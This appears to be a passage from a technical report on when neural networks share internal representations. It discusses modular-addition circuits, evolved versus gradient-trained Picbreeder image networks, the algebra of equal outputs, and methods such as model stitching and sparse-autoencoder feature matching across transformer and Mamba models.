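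A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices. (Mathematicians call these sets "representations", a different sense of the word from the one in this report's title.) For a clock, each frequency gives one set. For five cards, the simplest useful set assigns each reordering the number 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. This set is easy to learn but rules out only half of the 120 possible answers. Another set uses four-by-four matrices and can distinguish all 120.

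Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the five-card group, using the same architecture but different random seeds. Most learned two sets of matrices, typically the two just described. But others learned a different four-by-four set or one of two five-by-five sets, and some learned more than two sets. Networks that learned the same sets could also learn them in different orders.

These differences matter to anyone trying to alter a network. In the most closely studied network, erasing the four-by-four component from the middle layer raised the error from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which ruined its performance. A network that had learned only a five-by-five set would have no such component to erase.

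Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the claim that similarly trained networks are alike inside. In the strong version, the networks learn the same features and circuits. In the weak version, they follow common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. The researchers conclude that their evidence supports the weak version and counts against the strong one.

Researchers disagree even about the common principle. In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on reordering tasks under identical conditions and described a different algorithm, based on sorting the possible answers into groups called cosets. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, say that this finding refutes the claim that networks generally use the matrix method. Two teams can also describe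 similarly trained networks differently, so if one network is reported to use matrices and another cosets, the difference may lie in the analysis rather than in the networks.

### One algorithm after all?

McCracken and colleagues argue that clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all carry out the same abstract algorithm, a looser version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which is a result about finding a number from its remainders.

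For example, 9 + 5 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 or by 4. The numbers on a twelve-hour clock that leave 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11. Those that leave 2 when divided by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so it is the answer. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers evenly spaced around the clock.

A unit whose activation follows a cosine can pick out a coset. With a frequency of 4 on a twelve-hour clock, the cosine repeats every three hours, so it has the same value at 2, 5, 8 and 11. But this only works if the frequency and the modulus share a factor greater than 1, and a prime modulus such as 59 shares none with any smaller positive number.

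McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets, whose members produce similar activations rather than equal ones. On a thirteen-hour clock, a cosine with frequency 4 that peaks at 2 equals 1 there and 0.89 at both 5 and 12. The numbers 12, 2 and 5 are three hours apart, so they are almost a coset. This cosine alone barely separates 2 from the other two numbers, but adding cosines with frequencies 1 and 5 that also peak at 2 gives 2 a total of 3 and every other number at most 1.57.

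The abstract algorithm is to take a handful of frequencies, give each one units that respond to different approximate cosets, and combine them. A handful is enough because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues prove that if the frequencies are random, and each contributes a cosine of height 1 to the scores, the right answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ whenever

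m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where n is the modulus and m the number of frequencies. With ρ at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and eight for a modulus of 5,900.

The tests covered networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and both prime and composite moduli. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in all three types of network. Most first-layer units closely followed a simple cosine pattern in each input. After the input numbers were reordered to remove differences in frequency, units from a clock, a pizza and a network without attention looked alike. Replacing the units' activations with fitted waves preserved accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. With a modulus of 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

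Even described this loosely, the algorithm does not fit everything that adds correctly. A table listing all 3,481 sums for a modulus of 59 would be accurate without using any frequencies or cosets. The number of frequencies could also have grown differently. However, the evidence for a single algorithm across *all* groups is thin. McCracken and colleagues rely on Stander and colleagues' work for reorderings, did not test the groups in between, and offer the general claim as a conjecture.

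McCracken and colleagues' result does not show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong to separate the clock from the pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare the two to programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. Calling both methods one algorithm leaves out the pizza's extra factor and the fact that a single pizza circle fails on opposite numbers.

### Which description counts

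Boyle had already raised this difficulty about minds. Citing the philosopher Carl Craver, Boyle notes that one can describe the mechanism behind a capacity such as episodic memory in neurobiological detail or, more abstractly, as information processing. Two species might share the mechanism under the abstract description but not the detailed one.

The same is true of these networks, as three imaginary comparisons show.

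| What has to match | Two clocks with different frequencies | A clock and a pizza with the same frequencies | A clock and a table of all the sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers | Same | Same | Same |
| The approximate-coset algorithm | Same | Same | Different |
| The formula for the scores | Same | Different | Different |
| The frequencies | Different | Same | Different |

In the last two rows, the two clocks share a formula but use different frequencies, while the clock and the pizza use the same frequencies in different formulas. The descriptions therefore don't form a single scale from coarse to fine, and which pair is more alike depends on what the comparison is for.

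One might try to avoid the choice by requiring a match under several descriptions at once. In *Representational Kinds*, Smortchkova and Murez argue for something similar in cognitive science. They hold that representations form a natural kind only if they share properties at more than one level, such as what they represent, how the system processes them and what physically realizes them. People's representations of wombats have little in common except that they are about wombats. Representations of actions are better candidates for a kind because, besides being about actions, they have their own limits in working memory and characteristic patterns of brain activity.

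They give the example of two ways to multiply. A system that multiplies by repeated addition takes twice as many steps for 3 × 6 as for 3 × 3, but one that multiplies digit by digit does not. The timing is evidence of how the system multiplies, though it makes no difference to what the system computes. The pizza's low scores for opposite numbers are likewise evidence of how it adds. Smortchkova and Murez would not count an artificial system that recognized actions from an enormous table as having our kind of action representation, which suggests that the table of sums shouldn't count as the same kind of representation as the clock.

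Smortchkova and Murez allow that a kind need not be unified at every level and that being a kind comes in degrees. Their view is therefore less definite about the clock and the pizza, which produce the same answers and match under some other descriptions but not all. The two could share a kind of representation to a considerable degree. That is reasonable, but a researcher can't use it to predict whether a particular finding about one network will hold for the other.

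How much detail a comparison of two networks needs often depends on its purpose. A researcher who wants to remove one frequency from both networks needs to know that both use it. Predicting which sums will fail if only one circle survives requires knowing whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. The approximate-coset algorithm is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus.

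Researchers still can't make two networks share a representation by choosing a convenient purpose. On Boyle's account, our interests determine which questions we investigate, but whether a category gives successful answers depends on the world. Someone who used the clock formula to predict the failures of a damaged pizza network would get them wrong. A purpose like "understanding how networks add", however, is too vague to settle which row of the table to use. Boyle also accepts that reasonable people may disagree when nobody yet knows which description of a mechanism is most productive.

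How much can be predicted from two networks' learning histories also depends on how the networks are described. Nearly all the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained fitted their abstract algorithm, despite large differences in architecture, so knowing that two of them had especially similar histories would add little. The frequencies a network learns are harder to predict, because even networks that differ only in their seed often learn different ones. However, networks with one middle layer and no trainable embeddings tend to learn every possible frequency, so any two of them should match. McCracken and colleagues found that adding layers or trainable embeddings sharply reduces the number of frequencies, but they do not know why. Training records are most useful for predicting the formula. If two networks have circular embeddings and are not close to the transition, their width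 and type of attention are a good guide to whether each is a clock or a pizza.

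## Two networks that draw the same picture

Clock and pizza networks give the same answers by different methods, but their histories differ only in details such as the type of attention. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with the same output but very different histories. People bred some of them over many generations with no target in mind. The others learned to reproduce the bred networks' output through gradient descent, the error-reducing procedure that trained the cat and dog classifier.

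### Breeding a skull

Each of these networks draws a single picture. It takes the coordinates x and y of one pixel, the pixel's distance from the centre and a constant, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel of a 256 by 256 grid gives the whole picture. The picture therefore records the network's output for all 65,536 inputs, so two networks that draw the same picture give the same output for each of them.

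The units are unusual too. Some compute sines, and others compute a bell-shaped function, 2e^(−x²) − 1. That function has the same value, 0.56, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so anything the network builds from it alone will be the same on the left and the right.

The bred networks came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time. Visitors picked the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT made new networks from the ones that drew those pictures by changing weights, adding units and connections, and sometimes combining parents. Visitors could publish a picture for others to breed from. They could also change goals as they went, for example by breeding for teapots if an egg started to look like one. They found thousands of recognisable pictures.

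Kumar and colleagues studied three evolved networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rewrote each network as a stack of ordinary layers without changing what it computed. Then they kept that architecture, replaced the weights with random ones and trained the network for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. The resulting pictures look the same as the originals.

### Inside the two skulls

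Because every input is a pixel, each unit's activations across all inputs also form a picture. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Most units in the trained copy show irregular patches of fine detail, and nothing is symmetrical until the output, after 12 layers. The trained butterfly network builds its left and right wings separately. The evolved apple network represents the stem, body and background separately, while its trained copy mixes them.

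Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight widened the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. A weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem around. In the trained skull network, changing any weight only distorted the picture.

They describe the trained copies as having a *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity with several disconnected parts. The cat and dog classifier's representation would be fractured if it had one detector for cat fur and another for dog fur. A representation is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if turning down the response to fur also changes the response to grass. The ideal is a *unified factored representation*, which has one mechanism for each regularity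 and separate mechanisms for independent ones.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained skull is as orderly as the evolved one when viewed along different axes, as with the rotated networks that unit-by-unit matching gets wrong. Along the axes where its activations vary most, the trained skull looked only slightly tidier. They also changed random combinations of weights, which is equivalent to changing a single weight after a random rotation. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained one still fell apart. Networks built only from the standard units that turn negative totals into zero were also fractured.

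### Where the symmetry came from

Picbreeder recorded each picture's ancestry. In the skull's lineage, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything resembled a skull. A face with eyes and a mouth also preceded the skull. Later networks inherited these patterns and elaborated on them. This is common descent in the biological sense, and the skull's symmetry is homologous with its ancestors' symmetry. The other network was trained by gradient descent directly on the finished picture, which can reduce the error just as well by fitting the two halves separately.

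Having a target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues cite *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, a 2011 paper in which Woolley and Stanley gave NEAT some Picbreeder images as targets, with no people to guide it. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the original Picbreeder networks. This suggests they may be fractured, though a large network isn't necessarily fractured.

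The results of changing single weights may simply reflect how the networks were selected. Visitors chose among mutated networks, so a lineage was more likely to continue if its mutations often produced pictures that people liked. This favours networks whose weights can change without ruining the picture, which is almost exactly what the test measures. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a network's history affects its internal structure, but much weaker evidence that gradient descent generally produces bad representations.

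### Criticism and follow-up

The evidence comes from only three pictures, all from one website. The networks also did not need to generalise, because training covered every pixel they would ever draw. A network that had to draw thousands of different skulls might learn that skulls are symmetrical, and Kumar and colleagues suggest testing this in future. They judged the units by eye and showed the weight changes that made each method look best, although they also published the full set.

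They suspect that large language models are fractured too. One of their examples is GPT-3, a model from 2020, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both. This evidence is hard to interpret. The skull example shows that a fractured network can still behave perfectly, so GPT-4's success does not show that its arithmetic is unified. GPT-3's failure could also have had other causes.

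In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) consider the earlier evidence limited because people curated the process that produced the pictures. They also looked at the evolved networks' wiring, which is much sparser than usual. Kumar and colleagues had tried training with the skull network's original wiring, but all three runs got stuck without reproducing the picture. Do and colleagues kept the wiring pattern in the layered version, redrew the other weights at random and trained again. With suitable settings, they got partly regular units, many of them symmetrical, though never as orderly as the originals.

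They also started from densely connected networks and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its units more regular. To score the results, they changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three pictures at the same size, while theirs did better. The score is flawed because a weight that affects nothing passes the test. Still, these results suggest that some of the difference between the two skulls comes from which units connect to which, rather than from the order in which the patterns appeared.

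Changing the training objective also helps. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained butterfly networks alongside a small autoencoder that compressed their units' activations, and penalised the networks when the compression failed. In the successful runs, many more units were symmetrical. But the results depended on the random seed, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

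None of this shows that the difference affects later learning, which Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained each network to gradually change one region of the picture, such as the skull's mouth, and then change it back. After each of 30 such cycles, they measured the damage to the rest of the picture, on which the network received no training. The evolved networks showed less damage than the trained ones on all four natural changes, even though Lehman and Stanley had searched for the settings that best protected the trained networks. When the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, every network showed severe damage.

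The natural changes came from altering weights in the evolved networks, which could have given those networks an unfair advantage. So Lehman and Stanley had an image-editing model produce a smaller nose and a different open mouth. The evolved networks still preserved the skull better, though not every edit worked equally well. Adding spare units to the evolved networks made them forget more. Fresh networks trained to match the evolved networks' internal distances forgot less than ordinary copies, which suggests that the representation itself produced much of the benefit.

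Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote the original comparison and *Are UFOs Real?*, so there are still few independent tests. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder rebuilt with vision-language models in place of people, but the rebuild was meant to recreate the conditions of the search, not the quality of the representations.

### Why equal output leaves room for difference

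Some simple algebra explains how two networks can agree on every output and differ inside. Take a network with two layers of weights and nothing nonlinear between them. If x is the input, the middle layer's activations are h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. Now choose any invertible matrix G, meaning one whose effect another matrix G⁻¹ undoes. Replace W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹. The output is

W₂G⁻¹GW₁x = W₂W₁x

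exactly as before, but the middle layer's activations are now Gh.

Suppose G is diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first unit's activation by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. Photographs A, B and C have activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so C is at distance 1 from both A and B. After the change, the activations are (10, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 1), so C is still at distance 1 from A but is now at distance 10 from B. Any method that compares distances will detect a difference, although no output has changed.

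Predicting one network's units from weighted sums of the other's would give a perfect match here, since G can't add or remove information. But two networks with the same output can also differ in the information they carry. A middle layer may respond to grass even if the next layer ignores it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives a full description of two-layer linear networks that includes this freedom. Braun and colleagues used it to arrange a network's activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, without increasing its error on the task.

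They got a similar result with a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. They altered its weights until the activations for 1,024 training pictures together resembled an image of two elephants, without changing how it classified any training picture.

### When the output does constrain the inside

Researchers don't usually find elephants in networks they have simply trained, so Braun and colleagues asked what would lead a network to a representation that reflects its task. In their linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights does. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not, and neither does accuracy on new data, because the best solutions for new data still allow almost any arrangement of the middle layer.

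A network with one middle unit shows why. Let the input be 1 and the correct output 1, so that the two weights must satisfy w₁w₂ = 1. Adding noise e to the input changes the output by e whatever the weights are. Adding independent noise e₁ and e₂ to the weights changes it by

(w₁ + e₁)(w₂ + e₂) − 1 = w₂e₁ + w₁e₂ + e₁e₂

If the noise has mean zero and variance s², the average squared error is s²(w₁² + w₂²) + s⁴. For small s, that is about 2s² when both weights are 1, and about 100s² when they are 10 and 0.1. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights therefore rules out lopsided choices like diag(10, 1).

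In larger linear networks, the most robust solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the activations that the training inputs produce. Rotations and reflections preserve all distances, so the data completely determine the representational geometry. The same is true of solutions with the smallest possible squared weights. But the two requirements generally lead to different geometries unless the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. A network with the most robust solution and one with the smallest squared weights could therefore compute the same function and still not match perfectly.

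Training records can therefore help show whether two networks share the same geometry, which their outputs alone cannot. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes a network towards small-weight solutions. If two linear networks reached the smallest-weight solution for the same data, their geometry must match, even if they started from different seeds. The evidence for nonlinear networks is less complete. Braun and colleagues' digit classifiers had task-related representations when training began from small weights. Versions with the same outputs but rescaled, duplicated or useless extra units were generally less robust to noise in their weights.

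Requiring a network to do more can also narrow the range of representations it could learn, as the extra tasks did in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. For models trained on the same pair of tasks, the lowest CKA between seeds was 0.89.

Probabilities reveal more than a bare choice of answer. Many classifiers and language models compute the probability of answer y for input x as

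p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

where f(x) is the last middle layer's activations, g(y) is a list of numbers for that answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The dot stands for the inner product. It follows that

log[p(y|x) / p(z|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(z))

If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, these quantities all agree. If the answers' lists also differ in enough independent directions, the two last layers can differ only by an invertible matrix like G. Earlier layers may still differ in other ways.

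Trained models never agree exactly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) examines what follows when they nearly agree. One of its proofs uses two models that assign probabilities approaching 1 to the same answer, so this answer's contribution to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them shrinks to zero.

When models are this certain, a small divergence can hide a large internal difference. Suppose models P and Q both give "cat" a probability of 0.9998 for some photograph. P gives "dog" and "fox" 0.0001 each, while Q gives them 0.00019 and 0.00001. The divergence is only about 0.00017 because dog and fox are both so unlikely. But the log ratio of dog to fox is 0 in P and 2.94 in Q, so if the two models use the same g, their activations for this photograph are far apart in the direction that separates dogs from foxes.

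### What a network learns first

Two networks that learn the same features can represent them differently if they learn them in a different order. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes models trained to compute several features of their inputs. After a model had learned all of them, some features accounted for much more of the variation in its activations than others. The imbalance depended on how complex a feature was, when the model learned it, how common it was in the data and where it came in the output sequence.

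Networks usually learn simple features first, and these features take the larger share of the representation. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that training a model on the hard feature beforehand narrows the gap, but that learning order does not fully explain it. Nonlinear features also differ in that a network can represent them in several ways, and no weighted sum converts one into another. The paper also cites other researchers who have observed similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

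An imbalance like this can mislead anyone who compares networks by their similarity scores. For example, two networks might each have one unit for an easy feature and one for a hard feature, and be compared on four inputs that cover every combination. In one network, the easy unit switches between 3 and −3 and the hard unit between 1 and −1. In the other, the sizes are reversed. Both networks represent the same two features perfectly, yet the CKA between them is only about 0.22. The networks might give identical answers, which would not explain the low score, but a record of what each network learned first could help to explain it.

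### What history adds to behaviour

Boyle's suggestion is mainly useful when behaviour doesn't show whether two systems represent things in the same way, as with the skulls. The pictures alone give no way to tell the evolved network from its copy, but someone who also knew how each network came about could have made a good guess about which had symmetrical units.

However, the comparison shows only that networks with different histories can have different representations despite producing the same output. The suggestion also needs evidence that networks with similar histories share representations, and nobody has bred the skull image a second time to test this. Different histories don't guarantee different representations either, since changing the training objective brought some gradient-trained networks closer to the evolved style.

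The answer also depends on what "the same kind of representation" means. If all fractured representations count as one kind, two networks trained from different seeds to draw the skull would probably both have that kind, and their similar histories would be a good clue that they do. But the two networks might divide the skull into quite different pieces, and a researcher who had worked out one would then have to start again with the other.

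## Models of different architectures trained on similar data

Kumar and colleagues could compare their two skull networks layer by layer because both had the same architecture, but many models people want to compare have different architectures. For example, a safety researcher may want to know whether a finding about one company's language model holds for a competitor's, which has more layers and splits text differently.

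Two models with different architectures can't start from the same weights, because their weights differ in number and in what they connect. At most, they share their data and training objective. If they still form the same representations, those two parts of a learning history must matter most, and training records could help researchers compare quite different models. To test whether they do, researchers first have to match the models' parts, which is harder than matching the parts of networks that differ only in their seed.

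### Obstacles to matching

If one cat and dog classifier has 100 middle units and another has 300, a fur direction is a list of 100 numbers in the first and 300 in the second, so there is no angle between them to measure. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which studies language models that write by filling in masked text, instead compares directions by how much they raise or lower a model's score for each word in its vocabulary. Two models with the same vocabulary have equally long lists of scores. But some directions affect the output mainly through later layers, and their word scores may be uninformative.

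The paper compares directions number by number when the models have equal width, on the grounds that the directions lie in the same space. This is risky if the models were trained separately. Kapoor and colleagues had to rotate one transformer's activations to align them with another's, so a low score may only mean that the comparison left out such a rotation.

Differences in depth also make it hard to know which layers to compare. Layer 6 of a 12-layer model might correspond to layer 24 of a 48-layer model, if the deeper model does the same work in smaller steps. But the deeper model might reach the same stage by layer 10, or skip it. Researchers can compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other, 576 comparisons in this example, and see which layers match best. The highest of 576 scores may be fairly high by chance, so they also need to know how high it would be for unrelated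 models.

Models also divide up their inputs differently. One language model might process "unhappiness" as a single token and another as "un", "happi" and "ness", so the second has three sets of activations where the first has one. A simple remedy is to compare them only at points where both have processed the same text. Vision transformers divide pictures into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches if they are 16 pixels wide and 49 if they are 32 pixels wide, with each larger patch covering the area of four smaller ones.

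Even two models that split text into the same tokens may encode the same information at different positions. In a sentence about Paris, one model might encode the city at the word "Paris", while another encodes it at the next word or across several words. A token-by-token comparison would then show a large difference between the models, although both encode which city the sentence is about.

### Stitching

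Stitching avoids most of these problems by testing whether one model's late layers can work with another's activations. Researchers take the early layers of a sender, A, and the late layers of a receiver, B, and freeze the weights of both. They then train a small map s, the stitch, to connect them:

output = B_late(s(A_early(x)))

The stitch can have as many inputs as A has units and as many outputs as B needs, so A and B can have different widths. If the combined network is at least as accurate as B, researchers call the two models compatible at that layer.

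Unlike scores such as CKA, stitching tests whether a network can use the information in a representation. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites two studies in which such scores often failed tests based on the networks' behavior.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. Hernandez and colleagues extended it to layers of different shapes and to different architectures in *Model Stitching* (2022). They found that a stitched network could reach high accuracy even when a late layer of one network fed a much earlier layer of another, so a successful stitch does not reliably show which layers correspond.

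*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, is a poor guide to whether two models represent the same things. The experiment used pictures of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own background colour. One network had learned to name the colour and ignore the digit, and another had learned the reverse. When the colour network's early layers were connected to the digit network's later layers, the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone, at every layer tried.

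The colour network might still have passed on some information about the digits' shapes. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and used only such patches to train and test the stitch. The receiver had learned to recognise grey digits with 99 per cent accuracy. The stitched network classified the colours with 100 per cent accuracy at every layer.

For example, suppose the sender's activations are (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for green, while the receiver's late layers classify (2, 1) as "zero" and (1, −1) as "one". A stitch that maps (x, y) to (2x + y, x − y) will make the receiver classify every red patch as "zero" and every green patch as "one". When clusters are well separated, a stitch can often assign the sender's clusters to the receiver's classes, regardless of what the clusters or classes represent.

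Smith and colleagues got similar results without a sender network. They generated random clusters of numbers and stitched them into a classifier trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5 per cent at the first two of six layers but 100 per cent at the last three, compared with 76 per cent for the classifier on its own photographs. In a similar experiment with digits, accuracy fell when they made the clusters noisier and so harder to separate. They also stitched an ImageNet network into one that recognised birdsong. When joined just before the final layer, the combined network sorted ten classes of photograph with 88.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 78 per cent for the birdsong network on its own recordings.

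A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. A network trained on pictures with misleading textures made a poor sender for an ordinary ImageNet network, reaching 49 per cent at best. Smith and colleagues think the likely reason is that the sender was not very accurate at its own task, but the two networks may also represent objects differently. A stitch can also fail because training didn't find a good one.

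Smith and colleagues stitched each of these networks only to a partner with the same architecture, and only at matching layers. The results therefore do not test stitching between different architectures, but a stitch that can connect colours to digits could presumably do so across architectures too.

In reply, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to the features that don't affect each model's response. The colour network responds the same way to every digit, and the digit network responds the same way to every colour, but a test in which each digit always has the same colour can't reveal this. The paper proposes a form of stitching that accounts for such differences.

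It also argues that the result depends on what the stitch learns to match. Training it to give the right labels, or the receiver's usual answers, can be too lenient. Training it to reproduce the receiver's activations at the stitching layer can be too strict, because this penalises differences that later layers ignore. The paper's compromise is to train the stitched network to imitate the receiver's activations from the stitching layer up to the layer before the output. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights as a control, to see how much of the success comes from the stitch itself.

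### Anchors and linear maps

Another method describes each input by how similar it is to a few chosen inputs, called anchors. If h(x) is a network's list of activations for input x, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, the new description is

r(x) = (cos[h(x), h(a₁)], …, cos[h(x), h(aₖ)])

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists. This relative representation has k numbers, whatever the network's width.

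For example, suppose the anchors are a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog. A network with two units has activations (1, 0) for the cat and (0, 1) for the dog. Its activations for a photograph of a fox are (3, 4), so the fox's cosines with the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. A second network, with three units, has activations (0, 0, 2) for the cat, (0, 2, 0) for the dog and (0, 8, 6) for the fox. The cosines are again 0.6 and 0.8, so the two networks give the fox the same relative representation.

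If late layers learn to work from relative representations, researchers can move them from one network to another without training a stitching layer. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) reports that this works between separately trained networks, including some with different architectures, and for images, text, audio and graphs. Since no layer is trained to connect the two networks, success is better evidence that their representations were already arranged similarly.

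The method needs anchors that both networks can process and that mean the same in each. It can also miss a similarity. Multiplying the activations of the first unit in the two-unit network by 10 and adjusting the next layer to compensate, as in the previous section, changes the fox's cosines from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.99 and 0.13, even though the network gives the same answers. The method could also indicate a false similarity between networks trained on Smith and colleagues' coloured digits. If both networks form ten tight, evenly spaced clusters, a picture's similarities to ten anchors will be about the same in each, even though one network responds to colour and the other to shape.

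A more flexible approach is to fit a map of the form y = Mx + c, where x is one model's activations and y is the other's. For a map from 100 units to 300, the matrix M would have 30,000 entries. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps between small and large language models. They used activations from the residual stream, which each layer adds to and passes on.

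They then used the maps to transfer sparse autoencoders from a small model to a larger one. Using a transferred autoencoder as the starting point cut the compute needed to train one on the larger model by up to 50 per cent. They also transferred probes and steering vectors. Features related to meaning transferred noticeably differently from features related to structure, so a single score for how well two models match may hide a lot of variation.

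Steering vectors still work when transferred between models, which is stronger evidence of shared representations than a well-fitting map alone because it shows that corresponding directions have similar effects. But the map may stretch and combine units in any way that fits, so the models' representational vehicles match only up to a linear transformation.

### Transformer and Mamba

Researchers can also train a separate sparse autoencoder on each model's activations and match the features that the two autoencoders learn. When both models process the same text, each feature has one activation value per token. The lists of values are the same length even if the models have different widths, so researchers can correlate them.

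*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba. When a transformer processes a token, its attention can use all the earlier tokens. Mamba instead keeps a fixed-size state, a kind of running summary, and updates it with each token.

Apart from their architectures, the two models were similar. Pythia had 160 million weights and Mamba 130 million, both were trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and they used the same tokens and had the same width. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of architecture fairly well, but it avoids two of the obstacles to matching, differences in tokens and in width.

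Wang, Ge and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They ran both models on a million tokens of text and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most with its own. They also matched the Pythia features to those of a Pythia model trained from another seed, and to those from a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

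| Where researchers looked for the partner | Average correlation with the best partner |
|---|---|
| The same Pythia, with new autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

On this measure, changing both the seed and the architecture made only slightly more difference than changing the seed alone. More than 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Individual units showed almost no similarity, so comparing only units would have led to the opposite conclusion. Wang, Ge and colleagues repeated the comparison with RWKV, another alternative to the transformer, and the results also supported the conclusion that different architectures learn similar features.

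The gap between 0.76 and 0.74 may be slightly too small. Mamba has twice as many layers as the second Pythia, so each feature had 589,824 possible partners in Mamba and 294,912 in the second Pythia, and the best match from a larger pool tends to score higher. The effect may be slight, because many of the extra candidates probably duplicate features in neighbouring layers.

An average can also hide differences between simple and complicated features. The best matches tended to be simple, such as features for a particular word ending or punctuation mark. Features for more complicated themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that two such features could respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activated them most strongly. Features with correlations below about 0.2 mostly had no clear interpretation. Complicated features were also harder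 to match between models with the same architecture but different seeds.

A feature in Pythia's layer *l* most often had its best match near Mamba's layer 2*l*. This supports the idea that the deeper model does similar work in smaller steps, at least for these two models.

### The same algorithm, one token late

Wang, Ge and colleagues also examined how each model continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Dr Okafor" and later "Dr" again, a language model will often predict "Okafor". Transformers usually do this with two attention components. The first adds information about the previous token to each token, so "Okafor" is marked as following "Dr". At the second "Dr", the other component finds the token marked this way and copies it.

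Mamba has no attention components, so Wang, Ge and colleagues searched for the parts that do this work. They replaced some of Mamba's activations with activations from a text in which the earlier pair was different, and measured how far the score for the right answer fell. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score most. Mamba combines "Dr" and "Okafor" there, stores the result, and retrieves it at the second "Dr". The researchers conclude that both models carry out the same algorithm.

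However, Mamba writes the combined information into its state at the token after "Okafor", using a component that mixes a few neighbouring tokens. It could have done so at "Okafor" itself. The researchers saw the same delay in an early look at another task and do not know why it happens. Someone who compared the two models only at "Okafor" might conclude that Mamba had no such mechanism.

The models thus match in that both store each token with the one before it and then look it up, but they differ in where the information goes. A researcher trying to disable the mechanism in Mamba would need to know about the delay. Wang, Ge and colleagues add that they have described the similarity of the two mechanisms but have not measured it.

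### Two dictionaries for one model

Both sets of autoencoders in the first row of the table came from the same model, so the autoencoders themselves caused all the difference behind the 0.81. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter test and found a larger problem of this kind. They trained two autoencoders on one layer of the Pythia model with 160 million weights, using the same text in the same order and changing only the autoencoder's seed.

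Each feature has two directions, one that the autoencoder uses to detect it and one that it uses to rebuild the activations. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one, once for each kind of direction, to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the features met both conditions, compared with 30 per cent in a dictionary of 131,000 features for a layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B.

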